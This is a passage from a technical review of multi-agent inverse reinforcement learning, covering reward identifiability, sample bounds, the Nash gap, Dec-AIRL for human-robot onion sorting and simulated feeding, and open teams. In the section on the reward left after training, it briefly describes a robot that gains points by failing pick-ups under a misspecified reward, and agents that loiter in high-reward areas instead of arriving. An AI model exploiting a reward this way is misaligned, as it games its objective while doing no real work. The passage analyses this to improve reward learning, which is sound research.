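Here μ and ν are the two agents' policies, the sum runs over the partner's actions b, and V is the long-run value including entropy. Two sorters have 36 joint rewards in each state, and each sorter's policy provides five comparisons, ten in all. Apart from a constant added to every reward, which makes no difference, this leaves 25 unknowns per state even if the sorters share a reward, in addition to the ambiguity from shaping.

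Freihaut and Ramponi also rely on entropy to guarantee that the game has only one equilibrium, but as the belt example showed, this works only when the agents are noisy enough. With λ = 5, the stag hunt has one equilibrium in which the hunters almost always hunt the stag and another in which they hunt it only 0.8% of the time.

### How much data it takes

For a team in an ordinary equilibrium without randomisation, Freihaut and Ramponi prove that a number of samples of roughly the following order is enough:

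γ² R²ₘₐₓ × |S| × (|A₁| × |A₂| × … × |Aₙ|) / [(1 − γ)⁴ ε²]

Rₘₐₓ is the largest possible reward, |S| is the number of states, and ε is the most any agent could gain by deviating from the resulting policies. The product of the action counts is the number of joint actions, so the bound grows exponentially with team size. For quantal responses, the bound is also divided by Δ⁴, where Δ is the probability of the rarest action. If that probability falls from 10% to 1%, the bound rises ten-thousandfold.

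These are upper bounds, so a better method might need fewer samples. But they assume that the learner can try any joint action in any state and observe what follows. This isn't possible with human workers, because it would mean asking two of them to collide in each of 9,216 joint states.

*Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact rate for a simpler case, in which two players with n actions each repeat a one-shot game. The number of samples needed grows roughly as n/ε², where ε is now the error in the estimated set. It grows with n instead of n² because the learner has to estimate only how often each player takes each action, while Freihaut and Ramponi's learner also has to estimate where every joint action leads.

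Even in a one-shot game, demonstrations may not be enough to identify the feasible set of rewards. If a hunter always joins a partner in hunting the stag, then A ≥ B. If the hunter instead chose hares once in a million hunts, an exact equilibrium would require indifference, so A would equal B. These cases have very different feasible sets, but no realistic recording can distinguish them. Barbara and colleagues' rate therefore requires a minimum probability for every action that a player uses. Alternatively, the analyst can accept approximate equilibria, in which a player could gain up to α by switching. The number of samples then grows as n/(ε²α), so making α ten times smaller requires ten times as much data.

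### A team with a poor habit

A common reward makes it tempting to assume that the team has found the best joint policy. Imagine two people who carry a crate past a pillar many times a day. Each steps left (L) or right (R), and they always both step left. If all we assume is an equilibrium, the common reward must satisfy

R(L, L) ≥ R(L, R) and R(L, L) ≥ R(R, L)

R(R, R) can take any value, because getting there would require both carriers to change at once. Joint optimality adds the condition

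R(L, L) ≥ R(R, R)

Tian and colleagues give the general form of the feasible set under joint optimality:

R(s, a) = V(s) − γ E[V(s′)] − ζ(s, a)

The terms in V are the familiar shaping terms. The penalty ζ is zero for joint actions that the team takes and zero or more for all others. If we assume only that the team is in an equilibrium where nobody randomises, ζ must still be zero or more when one member departs from their usual action, but it can take any value when several do. Two sorters with six actions each have 35 joint actions that they don't take in a given state. Both sorters depart from their usual action in 25 of these, so the equilibrium assumption doesn't restrict the rewards for those 25.

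Now suppose a pallet used to block the right side of the pillar, and the carriers kept going left after someone removed it. The right side is quicker, so the true rewards are R(R, R) = 3, R(L, L) = 1, and 0 if they split up. Neither carrier gains by switching to the right alone, so the habit persists.

| Candidate reward | R(L, L) | Splitting up | R(R, R) | Equilibrium | Joint optimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
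| The true reward | 1 | 0 | 3 | Allowed | Excluded |
| Both sides equally good | 1 | 0 | 1 | Allowed | Allowed |
| The right side is dangerous | 1 | 0 | −10 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Splitting up is best | 1 | 2 | 0 | Excluded | Excluded |

An analyst who assumes joint optimality here rules out the true reward, and more recordings of the same pair won't correct the error. If the four rewards are all different, they can be ranked in 24 ways. Equilibrium allows eight of these rankings, and joint optimality allows six. The two that joint optimality excludes rank stepping right together first and stepping left together second, and they are the only ones of the eight in which the team could do better. Joint optimality therefore narrows the set only by assuming in advance that the team has no poor habit of this kind.

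Mistakes don't help much in identifying the reward here. The payoffs are the same as in the original stag hunt, with the left side in place of the hares. With λ = 5, each carrier steps right 0.8% of the time, and both step right about once in 16,000 trips. An analyst who uses the quantal response model and knows λ could explain these frequencies with R(R, R) = 3 and R(L, L) = 1, or with R(R, R) = −10 and R(L, L) = 0.9.

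The turn-taking model behind MA-AIRL does worse because it assigns higher probability to joint actions with higher common reward. Since the pair almost never steps right together, the analyst would infer that doing so is nearly 2 points worse than stepping left together, when it is actually 2 points better.

### When the equations have one solution

Describing the reward with a few features can reduce the number of unknowns. Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, work out when this is enough to identify the reward. They study two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and assume that the players are in a quantal response equilibrium and that the payoff is a weighted sum of d known features. If the players have m and n actions, their behaviour gives m + n − 2 linear equations for the weights.

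Liao and colleagues prove that the weights are unique if and only if the matrix of coefficients has rank d, which means that d of the equations are independent. Two players who each have six actions supply ten equations in total, so they can determine at most ten weights, and fewer if some of the equations follow from the others.

The same algebra works for a common reward, except that one player's equations change sign. The crate example can use two features, "both step the same way" and "both step right", with splitting up worth 0. This gives two weights and one equation per carrier. If the carriers step right with probabilities p and q, the coefficients are (2q − 1, q) for the first carrier and (2p − 1, p) for the second. The coefficient matrix has rank 2 exactly when p and q differ. The pair with the poor habit has p = q, so its recordings can't determine both weights.

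An entropy-regularized zero-sum game has only one quantal response equilibrium, so an analyst can safely pool recordings of many matches. Pooling can mislead with teams, because a team game can have several equilibria. If half the pairs of carriers in a warehouse always go left and half always go right, the pooled data make each carrier appear to pick a side at random, although no pair did. The equations would then imply that the two sides are equally good.

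When the rank is too low, Liao and colleagues return a confidence set instead of a single estimate. With high probability, the set contains every weight vector that fits the true behaviour and is within a chosen size limit. Its distance from the true feasible set shrinks in proportion to the inverse square root of the number of samples.

### Why equal performance can hide bad responses

If many rewards explain the same behaviour, it may seem enough to match the team's performance. The value gap measures how far the learned policies fall short of the experts' return, assuming that everyone follows them. The Nash gap measures how much one agent could gain by abandoning its learned policy:

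Nash gap = maxᵢ max over πᵢ′ of [Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(π)]

*Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) compares drivers who follow every recommendation from a navigation app with drivers who take a different route if it suits them better. The value gap is the right measure for the first group but not the second.

Tang and colleagues proved that learned policies can match the experts' frequencies of states and joint actions exactly and still give an agent an incentive to deviate, with a possible gain proportional to the length of the task. A deviation can lead to states the experts never visited. The demonstrations don't show how the experts would have responded there, so the learned policies may respond in a way that benefits the agent that deviated.

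Joint IRL and direct copying both have a worst-case guarantee that weakens in proportion to 1/β, where β is the frequency of the experts' least-visited state. With one expert, IRL has a better guarantee than direct copying because the learner can practise in the environment. But in a team, the learner can't find out by practising what the other experts would have done after a deviation.

If a team shares a common reward and the experts are jointly optimal, the Nash gap can never exceed the value gap, because no deviation can earn more than the experts do. When the learned policies match the experts' return, nobody can gain by deviating, but the policies may still respond badly to a mistake. Suppose that a robot takes over from the second carrier and waits to see which way the person steps. The person always stepped left in the recordings, so the robot has not learned how to respond to a step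 right and drops the crate whenever the person takes one, even by accident. This failure adds nothing to the Nash gap because the person has no incentive to step right.

The poor habit can produce the opposite result. If the person goes right and the robot happens to follow, the score rises from 1 to 3. The Nash gap is 2, and the deviation helps everyone. A useful test for a human-robot team would therefore also measure the return after the person breaks the routine.

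*Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) shows that if the experts visit every state and the learner matches their states and actions exactly, the learner recovers their policies and the Nash gap is zero. Matching only the states is not enough, even in a cooperative game. In the paper's example, two players earn an average of 2/3 per step by choosing the same action. If one of them switches, the pair still visits all three states equally often but loses 1 per step. A robot trained to reproduce the states a team visits, without a record of who did what, could make this kind of error.

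Bergerault and colleagues also derive a guarantee for experts whose best policies don't depend on what the others do. With two agents, γ = 0.95 and rewards between −1 and 1, the Nash gap is at most 1,600 times the average error in the copied action probabilities. Since the gap can't exceed 40, the guarantee is informative only for errors below 0.025. It also doesn't cover most shared work, because the best action there depends on what the partner does.

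### Remedies and what they cost

Asking the experts about unvisited states would solve the problem. Tang and colleagues give one algorithm that does this and another that reweights existing demonstrations, which must cover every state. Both algorithms consider every possible deviation, and the number of deviations grows exponentially with the number of states. Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Equilibria from Data*, avoid the exponential computation for two players with opposed rewards. Halving the target Nash gap multiplies their bound on the number of questions by 16 if they have a tool that computes best responses, and by 256 if they don't. They also prove that for any method that can't ask questions, there are games in which the Nash gap stays constant even with infinite data.

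Demonstrations with varied partners can reveal rewards that can't be identified from one pair's routine. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2021), the learner chooses its policy first, and a partner who knows the common reward responds. The paper shows that the learner can infer the reward efficiently if its own policy strongly affects what happens next. At the pillar, a robot could tell the person that it will step right with probability q. Stepping left then earns the person an expected 1 − q, and stepping right earns 3q, so the person should switch from left to right when q passes 1/4. If R(R, R) were 1, the person should switch at 1/2, and if it were negative, the person should never switch.

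The switching point therefore reveals the reward, which could not be inferred from the habit. The drawback is that up to a quarter of the trips before the switch end with the two carriers pulling in different directions. The method also requires the person to react to the robot instead of following the old habit. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (2026) extends learning during interaction to partners whose rewards are neither identical nor opposed.

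Demonstrations from varied environments need similarly careful interpretation. Suppose slowing the left side subtracts k from R(L, L). The habitual pair stays on the left until k reaches 1, when stepping right alone becomes as good as staying. An analyst who assumes joint optimality would infer from the switch that R(R, R) = 0. An analyst who assumes only an equilibrium would correctly infer that stepping left together was worth 1 more than splitting up before the slowdown, but still would not know R(R, R).

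It can also help to allow for imperfect demonstrators. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) assign each demonstrator a declared level of suboptimality and keep only the set of rewards consistent with all of them. Their method is for single agents, but it can treat a pair of carriers as one. If the analyst declares that the left-going pair falls at most 2 points short of the best, R(R, R) can be as high as 3 and the true reward stays in the set. Adding a second pair that goes right, and declaring it optimal, narrows R(R, R) to between 1 and 3. However, declaring a shortfall of at most 1 for the first pair would have excluded the true reward again.

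Restricting the form of the reward requires no extra demonstrations, but each restriction can exclude the true reward. Freihaut and Ramponi consider rewards that are a sum of one term per agent. In the zero-sum case they analyse, behaviour can determine such a reward up to a constant, but a sum of this kind can't represent the collision penalty at the belt. Tian and colleagues use a symmetry that would require stepping left together and stepping right together to be equally good, which is false at this pillar. Goktas and colleagues restrict the payoffs to a known formula with unknown parameters, and can then find suitable parameters in polynomial time for a large class of games. Their method requires someone to choose the right formula and a way to compute or simulate the payoffs for any parameters tried.

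Barbara and colleagues recommend estimating the whole feasible set and choosing a reward only once its use is clear. This avoids an arbitrary choice during learning, but the robot must still decide how to act. If it plans for the worst reward in the carriers' equilibrium set, it will keep going left, because R(R, R) could be very low. The set also shows that the most informative experiment here would be a single slow trip with both carriers on the right.

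## Learning a common reward from local views

Most of the multi-agent methods described so far produce policies that take the full state as input, so a robot using one at the conveyor would have to guess whether its partner has judged an onion bad. Sengadu Suresh and colleagues designed Dec-AIRL to avoid this. The method learns a common reward from recordings of the whole team, but each policy takes as input only what one team member can see.

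### Where the workers affect each other

Dec-AIRL models the team as a Dec-MDP. In some joint states, called interaction states, what happens next and what the team earns depend on both workers' actions together. In all the others, each worker's part of the job proceeds separately:

T(s, a, s′) = Tᵢ(sᵢ, aᵢ, sᵢ′) × Tⱼ(sⱼ, aⱼ, sⱼ′)

R(s, a, s′) = Rᵢ(sᵢ, aᵢ, sᵢ′) + Rⱼ(sⱼ, aⱼ, sⱼ′)

For example, while one worker turns an onion over in front of their face, the other can drop a bad onion in the bin and earn the team the same reward whatever the first worker does. When both workers have their hands over the belt, the reward has to depend on what they both do.

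In the sorting model, a variable in each local state records whether both workers are reaching in at once. This variable should have the same value for both workers, which leaves 48 × 48 = 2,304 joint states in which they interact and another 2,304 in which they don't. If we leave the next state out of the reward, the states without interaction need only 2 × 48 × 6 = 576 separate rewards instead of 2,304 × 36 = 82,944 joint ones.

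The modeller has to know in advance where interactions can happen. If the workers shared a bin and the modeller overlooked it, separate rewards couldn't represent the harm from two hands meeting there. However, the published algorithm doesn't impose the split on the learned reward. It scores every joint step the same way, so it has to learn from the data which actions matter only in combination.

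The interaction variable also gives each policy some information about the partner. A worker whose policy used only the state of its own hand and onion could not wait to let the partner through. But at least one worker has to learn to go ahead when the variable is on, because waiting leaves the state unchanged in this model, and if both waited they would wait forever.

### A round of training

Dec-AIRL starts with the joint demonstrations, random policies and a random discriminator. It doesn't need a formula for the transition probabilities, but it does need a simulator to practise in. Training repeats five steps:

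1. The two policies act together in the simulator, which produces new joint trajectories.
2. The algorithm draws joint states and actions from these trajectories and from the demonstrations.
3. The discriminator learns to tell the two samples apart. Its loss on each example is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct source, so about 0.1 for a probability of 90% and 2.3 for 10%.
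4. Each simulated step receives the reward log D − log(1 − D), as in single-agent AIRL. Both workers get the same number.
5. The policies train on this reward with a version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm.

Dec-AIRL has a single discriminator that receives both workers' states and actions, whereas MA-AIRL has separate discriminators. Dec-AIRL can therefore give a low score to two simultaneous reaches, even if each reach would look normal alone.

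The last step uses centralised training with decentralised execution. A central critic receives the joint state and predicts the discounted reward still to come. Each worker has an actor, a network that turns its local state into action probabilities. The advantage is how much better the outcome is than the critic predicted. When it is positive, training makes the actions taken more likely.

The critic's wider view makes this signal less noisy. Suppose the robot is in the same local state on two occasions, but its partner is about to bin an onion on one and return it to the belt on the other. If the team can expect 4 more points in the first case and 2 in the second, a central critic can predict both values. A critic limited to the robot's view would predict the average, 3, each time, and the robot would be credited or penalized for what its partner did with the onion.

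PPO also limits how far a policy can move in one update. If wᵢ is the probability that actor i now gives to the action it took, divided by the probability before the update, and A is the advantage, the actor maximises

E[min(wᵢA, clip(wᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)] + σH(πᵢ)

where "clip" keeps wᵢ within the stated range and H is the policy's entropy, which encourages the actor to keep trying alternatives. With ε = 0.2, a common setting, an actor that held back half the time gains nothing in that update from raising the figure above 60%.

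After training, the robot needs only the actor for the worker it replaces. Cameras supply the robot's local state, the actor selects one of the six actions, and a motion planner turns the action into arm movements. The choice of planner affects how easy the robot is to work beside. Sengadu Suresh found the default planner often produced convoluted paths, while planning in terms of joint angles gave short, smooth ones.

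### When demonstrators have different habits

Suppose two of the recorded pairs always let the left-hand worker go first, the other two always let the right-hand worker go first, and the recorded state doesn't show which pair is working. Dec-AIRL's actors choose separately, so they can't reproduce this mixture. If each chose to go first half the time, they would collide in a quarter of cases.

What the actors learn instead depends on how the algorithm measures the mismatch. AIRL minimises the reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence:

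KL(π ‖ πᴱ) = Σ π log(π / πᴱ)

where πᴱ stands for the experts' behaviour. This becomes infinite if the learned team does something that the experts never do. The only way for separate actors to avoid that here is for one of them always to go first, which gives a divergence of log 2, or about 0.69. Behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to predict the recorded actions directly, minimises the divergence in the other direction. It penalises the policy for leaving out things the experts did, and would produce the two workers who collide a quarter of the time.

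Dec-AIRL therefore tends to settle on one habit. This avoids collisions within the trained pair, but a robot that has learned always to go first may collide with a person who also expects to go first. The learned reward could still be useful then, because an ideal discriminator would score both habits equally, and the robot could retrain with the new partner. In practice, a mixture of habits in the demonstrations may also make the reward harder to learn. Haynam and colleagues identify demonstrations that contain different equilibria as an obstacle to recovering the reward.

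### Feeding a simulated patient

Sengadu Suresh and colleagues first tested Dec-AIRL in Assistive Gym, a simulator of care tasks. A robot arm with seven joints brings a spoonful of food to a seated patient, who moves towards the spoon. The spoon has to touch the patient's mouth. Any other contact between the robot and the patient counts as an adverse interaction and is penalised in proportion to its force. The 100,000 steps of demonstrations came from a model trained by reinforcement learning, not from people.

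They compared Dec-AIRL with MA-AIRL and with Co-GAIL, an imitation learning method that, like MA-AIRL, assumes everyone sees the full state. The first three columns of numbers are their averages over 100 episodes, and the last column is calculated from those averages.

| Method | Steps | Adverse interactions | Total reward | Adverse interactions per ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 24.5 | 4 | 148.6 | 1.6 |
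| Dec-AIRL | 35 | 7 | 143.2 | 2.0 |
| MA-AIRL | 131.2 | 12 | 108 | 0.9 |
| Co-GAIL | 164.5 | 19 | 91.4 | 1.2 |

Dec-AIRL earned 96% of the expert's reward, compared with 73% for MA-AIRL and 62% for Co-GAIL. Its robot touched the patient in the wrong place less often per feeding but more often per step, so the lower total came from finishing sooner. A patient would presumably care most about the total, but seven unwanted contacts per spoonful is still a lot.

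The differences in reward and adverse interactions were statistically significant (p < 0.0005). But the test compared episodes, so it shows that the trained policies differed, not how much the results would vary if each method were trained again from a different random start. The methods were also tuned unequally. Dec-AIRL used PPO settings that earlier work had tuned for the same family of physics simulators, whereas the other two methods used their default settings.

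The test conditions also favoured Dec-AIRL. MA-AIRL and Co-GAIL trained on the exact full state, including the patient's joint angles and the force the patient felt. Sengadu Suresh and colleagues then tested all three policies with an offset of 0.1 added to the patient's state, to imitate the errors of a real camera. Dec-AIRL's robot had learned without the patient's private variables, so it relied less on their accuracy. It must still have used some estimate of the mouth's position, and it isn't clear how much the offset affected that estimate.

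### Sorting onions with a person

For the sorting task, the three methods learned from 40 trajectories recorded from the four human pairs described earlier. Sengadu Suresh and colleagues measured how often each learned policy chose the same action as a reference policy. All three methods improved with more data, and Dec-AIRL scored highest at each amount. The test used 25,000 states taken from the recordings, about as many as the whole dataset contains, so it probably measures how well the methods fitted these sessions more than how well they would do with new people.

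The best Dec-AIRL policy led to 27 adverse interactions across 2,304 states (1.2%), compared with 96 for MA-AIRL (4.2%) and 153 for Co-GAIL (6.6%). There are also 2,304 joint states in which both workers are reaching in, so the researchers may have counted over possible situations instead of over a period of work. If so, a situation that almost never arises would count as much as one that arises with every onion, and the percentages wouldn't predict how often a person would bump into the robot.

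In the final test, a UR3e robot arm worked opposite lab members who hadn't taken part in the research. Each of the five sessions used ten artificial onions. MA-AIRL was the only baseline, because it had matched the reference actions better than Co-GAIL.

| Average per session | Two people | Person and robot, MA-AIRL | Person and robot, Dec-AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad onions in the bin | 4 | 3 | 3 |
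| Good onions in the bin | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Good onions left on the table | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Bad onions left on the table | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Precision | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Recall | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.75 |

Dec-AIRL had higher recall than MA-AIRL, but the two human-robot teams binned the same number of bad onions on average, and the same number of good ones. Recall differed because the MA-AIRL batches contained an average of five bad onions and the Dec-AIRL batches four. Even if each policy had five sessions of its own, the teams would have binned 15 of 20 bad onions with Dec-AIRL and 15 of 25 with MA-AIRL, a difference that chance could easily produce.

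Precision and recall are also poor measures of Dec-AIRL's main aim, which was to help the robot share the belt. They depend largely on how well the team recognises blemishes, and both robots used the same object detector. Sengadu Suresh and colleagues give no count of adverse interactions for the physical sessions, but they show photographs of one that occurred with the MA-AIRL policy. The robot classified the person's onion as blemished and predicted that it would go into the bin. The person thought the onion was good and put it back on the belt just as the robot was putting down its own.

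The human sorters followed a fixed routine, which made the sessions comparable but removed the main reason to model a teammate as a decision-maker. The single-agent shortcut described earlier works for a partner who follows a fixed routine. The physical sessions therefore can't show whether Dec-AIRL handles a partner who adapts, and they didn't include a single-agent method for comparison.

### The missing baseline

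Sengadu Suresh and colleagues attribute Dec-AIRL's advantage to its decentralised model, but there is another possible explanation. MA-AIRL and Co-GAIL learned to rely on information that was exact in training but unreliable in use, and they might have done much better if they had been trained on unreliable information.

In an invented example, a robot holds a good onion while its partner inspects another. The robot can return its onion to the belt now or wait. Half the onions are bad, and the partner bins those and returns the good ones. Returning the robot's onion earns a reward of 1 if the belt is free and −5 if the partner is returning an onion at the same time. Waiting earns 0. The robot uses its camera to predict whether the partner will judge the other onion bad, and the prediction is wrong either 30% or 10% of the time.

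| What the robot's policy trained on | Average score, 30% errors | Average score, 10% errors |
|---|---|---|
| The partner's actual judgment, replaced by the camera's guess in use | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| The robot's own state only | 0 | 0 |
| The camera's guess, in both training and use | 0 | 0.2 |

A policy trained on the partner's actual judgment puts its onion down whenever the partner's onion is guessed to be bad. When 30% of guesses are wrong, this leads to a collision in 15% of cases. The policy without this information always waits, because putting the onion down would earn an average of −2. The third policy uses the guess when it is accurate enough to help and otherwise waits. It does at least as well as either of the others in both columns.

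The published experiments compared policies like the first two. They support the practical claim that one should not train a robot on information it won't have, but they don't show that a local view is better than a noisy view of the whole. Showing that would require a version of MA-AIRL trained with realistic errors.

Dec-AIRL assumes that each agent observes its local state perfectly. The robot's judgment of the onion in its gripper is part of that state, but it comes from an object detector that makes mistakes. In an average session, the human-robot team binned five onions, two of which were good. Sengadu Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that sensor noise can make an agent uncertain about its own state, in which case a more general Dec-MDP or a Dec-POMDP would be appropriate.

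The model also gives every action the same duration, although a person may place an onion in half the time the robot needs. The belt could be free when the robot starts to reach and occupied when it arrives. Sengadu Suresh lists this among the problems for future work. Another is that the discriminator weights every step equally. If conflicts make up 1% of the steps, a discriminator that guesses at random on those and classifies the rest correctly is still right 99.5% of the time. Sengadu Suresh suggests giving more weight to important steps and including demonstrations of failures, so that the reward reflects how bad a collision is.

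### The reward left after training

Dec-AIRL returns a policy for each worker and a common reward, but the experiments tested only the policies. Good policies are not enough to show that the reward is correct, or even that it would be useful to another robot.

The reason is that the training signal, f − log π, depends on the current policy π. As with a single expert, the signal falls to 0 for every joint action if the policies match the demonstrators exactly. The published algorithm returns the latest version of this signal as the common reward, so after an exact match, a new robot trained on that reward alone would have nothing to learn from.

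A user could instead extract f from the discriminator, but f is tied to the demonstrators' environment and partners. The reward estimate inside f, called g, is the best candidate for a reward that transfers to new environments and partners. However, Dec-AIRL lets g depend on actions, so Fu and colleagues' proof that g recovers the true reward doesn't apply.

The imaginary sorters who seem to love holding onions show what can go wrong. Suppose g gives 5 points for each attempt to pick up an onion and subtracts 5 for putting it down. People almost never fumble, so for them the two cancel, and nothing in their recordings would rule out this reward. But a robot whose gripper fails on one attempt in five also earns 5 points for each failed attempt. It averages 6.25 points for each onion it picks up and loses 5 when it puts the onion down, so it gains an average of 1.25 points per cycle, whether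 or not it sorts anything.

The true reward in the feeding simulator was known, so Sengadu Suresh and colleagues could have checked the reward that Dec-AIRL learned against it. They did not measure the correlation between the two, as Yu and colleagues had when testing MA-AIRL, or train new agents on the learned reward, as Jeon and colleagues had with their own method.

### Has anyone tested whether the reward transfers?

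The direct successors to Dec-AIRL haven't filled this gap. Sengadu Suresh and colleagues extended the method in 2024 to teams whose members come and go, and in 2025 to partners whose condition changes, for instance through fatigue. Both times they used Dec-AIRL as a baseline and compared the policies on measures such as episode reward and sorting speed. There still seems to be no published experiment in which someone froze Dec-AIRL's common reward and used it to train a new robot, let alone for a different belt or partner.

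In the single-agent study *Does Latent Context Help?*, Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026) learned rewards from 3,186 voyages by cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic. They froze each reward, trained a new agent on it from scratch, and counted how often the agent reached destinations held out from training. An agent moving at random reached them 8.9% of the time.

One variant of AIRL learns a separate adjustment for each ship. The policy it trained alongside the reward reached only 4.2% of the destinations, but a new agent trained on the same frozen reward reached 59.2%. A reward can therefore be useful even when the policy trained alongside it performs poorly. Conversely, maximum causal entropy IRL with a simple linear reward produced the most realistic routes, but a new agent trained on that reward reached at most 38.5% of the destinations. That figure then fell to 17.5%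 as the agent learned to loiter in high-reward areas instead of arriving.

The state-only version of g, which Dec-AIRL dropped, was the most successful reward in this test, at 80.9%. It might be worth trying again in reward learning for teams. At the conveyor, the state includes where each hand is, how each worker has judged the onion and whether both are reaching in, so a state-only reward could represent much of what matters.

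Passing this kind of test doesn't prove that a method has found the expert's true reward. Agents trained on a frozen score from GAIL's discriminator, which in theory isn't a reward, reached 61.7% of the destinations. The new agents also sailed on the same map and moved under the same rules as the old ones, so the test checked whether a reward could teach a new learner, but not whether it would still work if the map or rules changed.

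That second kind of transfer generally needs more varied demonstrations. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives conditions under which a reward learned from one expert transfers to environments that differ only slightly from the original. For transfer to any environment, it requires at least two experts who share a reward but act under sufficiently different transition probabilities. In the gripper example, people wearing slippery gloves could provide the second set of demonstrations. They would also fail on some attempts, but they wouldn't needlessly pick up and put down onions, which would rule out the reward that encourages the robot to do this.

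Collecting such data takes time, so it helps to choose the conditions well. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) first cycle through all the available environments to get a reliable estimate of the reward, then request demonstrations in those that should reduce the remaining uncertainty most. The amount of data their guarantee requires doesn't grow with the number of environments, and in their experiments the method needed significantly fewer demonstrations.

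These results concern single agents. With two workers, changing the belt, the tools or the partner could provide the variety. Sengadu Suresh and colleagues recorded four pairs of people, but Dec-AIRL pools the recordings as if they came from one team. Keeping the pairs separate would allow a test of whether a reward learned from three of them could train a robot to work with someone from the fourth.

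## Teams whose members come, go or tire

The robot that Sengadu Suresh and colleagues trained with Dec-AIRL treats every partner alike. The model also assumes that the partner stays and works the same way for the whole job. But people differ, and they may leave to do other things or get tired. A model can account for this by adding a variable for who is present or what condition they are in. It is harder to decide whether the reward should also depend on that variable.

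### A reward for each kind of person

Nikolaidis, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Efficient Model Learning from Joint-Action Demonstrations for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, studied a task in which an industrial robot holds a box while a person refinishes one of its surfaces. People want the box in different positions, so the robot has to work out which position suits the person it is working with.

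Fifteen people supplied the demonstrations. Each chose both their own actions and the robot's, in alternation, so a recording shows how one person thought the pair should work. An algorithm then grouped the recordings into types, each represented by a table of the probability of each action given the previous one. It started with random tables, assigned each recording to the table that made it most probable, recomputed each table from its recordings, and repeated the last two steps until the assignments stopped changing. This is a form of expectation-maximisation in which the missing information is the person's type. The researchers stopped adding types at four, when one more would not have made the groups much tighter. The types differed in whether the box went left or right and in whether the person had it tilted and lowered.

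Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship method then learned a separate reward for each type. To use these rewards with a new person, the robot needs a mixed-observability MDP (MOMDP), a model in which it can see only part of the state. Here the robot could see the box's position and tilt, which had 726 possible combinations, but not the person's type, and the model had 2,904 states in all.

The robot updates its belief about the person's type as it watches their hand. For example, if a hand movement to the left is four times as likely from someone who wants the box on the left, one such movement raises the probability of that type from 50% to 80%, and a second raises it to 94%. The policy accounts for this uncertainty, so the robot may wait for more evidence before it moves the box.

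Thirty-six other people took part in the experiment, and the analysis covers 30 of them. Two skipped a page of the questionnaire, and the researchers removed four more at random to keep the groups equal in size. Everyone worked under three conditions, in varying order: commanding the robot by voice, working with a robot that used rewards an expert had written by hand for four types, and working with one that used the learned types and rewards.

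| Average in seconds (standard deviation) | Voice commands | Hand-written rewards | Learned rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 107.4 (33.0) | 111.4 (8.9) | 102.8 (8.3) |
| Time the person was idle | 89.8 (33.7) | 92.9 (7.7) | 85.2 (8.3) |

The differences in average time were not statistically significant. Completion times varied much less with the learned rewards than with voice commands, because some people took a long time to work out which commands would bring the box to a comfortable position. A later analysis of the same data found that voice commands were significantly faster at one of the four places where people stood, because a few simple movements were enough there, and that the learned rewards were significantly faster at two others.

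Participants agreed more strongly that the robot anticipated their actions when it used the learned rewards than when they commanded it (p < 0.01). This was almost guaranteed, since a robot that waits for commands can't anticipate anything. The comparison with the hand-written rewards is more informative. The expert had revised those rewards several times until the robot's behaviour was satisfactory, yet people found the robot with learned rewards more responsive (p = 0.01). Nikolaidis and colleagues attribute this to how people were grouped, because the expert had sorted them only by where they ended up, while the algorithm used the whole sequence of actions.

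It is less clear that the four types had different goals. The preferred position of the box depended on where the researchers told participants to stand. If the state had included the person's location, a single reward for bringing the surface within comfortable reach might have explained all four types.

Grouping by behaviour can also make a habit look like a preference. It would separate the carriers at the pillar into pairs who always go left and pairs who always go right. This avoids the mistake of pooling them, but the reward learned for each group would probably favour that group's side, even if all the carriers wanted the same thing.

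### When the team itself changes

In 2024, Sengadu Suresh and colleagues extended Dec-AIRL to open teams, whose members can arrive or leave during the task. In one of their examples, a robot arm assembling a table can put the parts in place alone, but it needs a person to drive in the screws while it holds a part still. In a closed model such as the Dec-MDP, the person stays from start to finish.

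Their open model, the oDec-MDP, adds a variable c that records who is on the team. The joint state and joint action cover only the current members, and one of the available actions calls in somebody else. The probability of a demonstration is

P = ρ(c⁰, s⁰) ∏ₜ [∏ᵢ πᵢ(aᵢᵗ | sᵢᵗ)] Pr(cᵗ⁺¹ | cᵗ, aᵗ) T(sᵗ⁺¹ | sᵗ, aᵗ, cᵗ⁺¹)

where the inner product runs over the members present at time t. The actions first determine the next team, and the new team then helps determine the next state.

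Leaving absent members out makes the problem smaller. In the table task, each agent has eight actions and up to 11 × 7 × 3 = 231 local states, which describe the current subtask, its progress and the level of collaboration. A robot working alone therefore has at most 1,848 state-action combinations. With a person present, the maximum rises to about 3.4 million.

The learning algorithm, oDec-AIRL, works like Dec-AIRL except that the discriminator also receives c, so the common reward can depend on who is present. The reward must depend on this to balance finishing sooner against taking up a person's time.

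Demonstrations may provide little information about that trade-off. Suppose that calling the person three steps early would finish the table one step sooner. If the demonstrators never call early, three steps of the person's time must be worth more than one step of delay, but one step of their time could be worth half a step of delay or 50 steps. Only a case in which the team calls early would set an upper limit on that value.

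### Whose time does an open team save?

Sengadu Suresh and colleagues compared oDec-AIRL with Dec-AIRL in two simulated tasks. In the first, firefighters put out three fires on a three-by-three grid, and the first firefighter can call in the others. The second task was the table assembly. The column below for all members' steps is the sum of the other columns.

| Task and method | First agent's steps | Second agent's steps | Third agent's steps | All members' steps | Episode reward |
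|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fires, up to two agents, oDec-AIRL | 18.06 | 13.06 | n/a | 31.12 | 32.22 |
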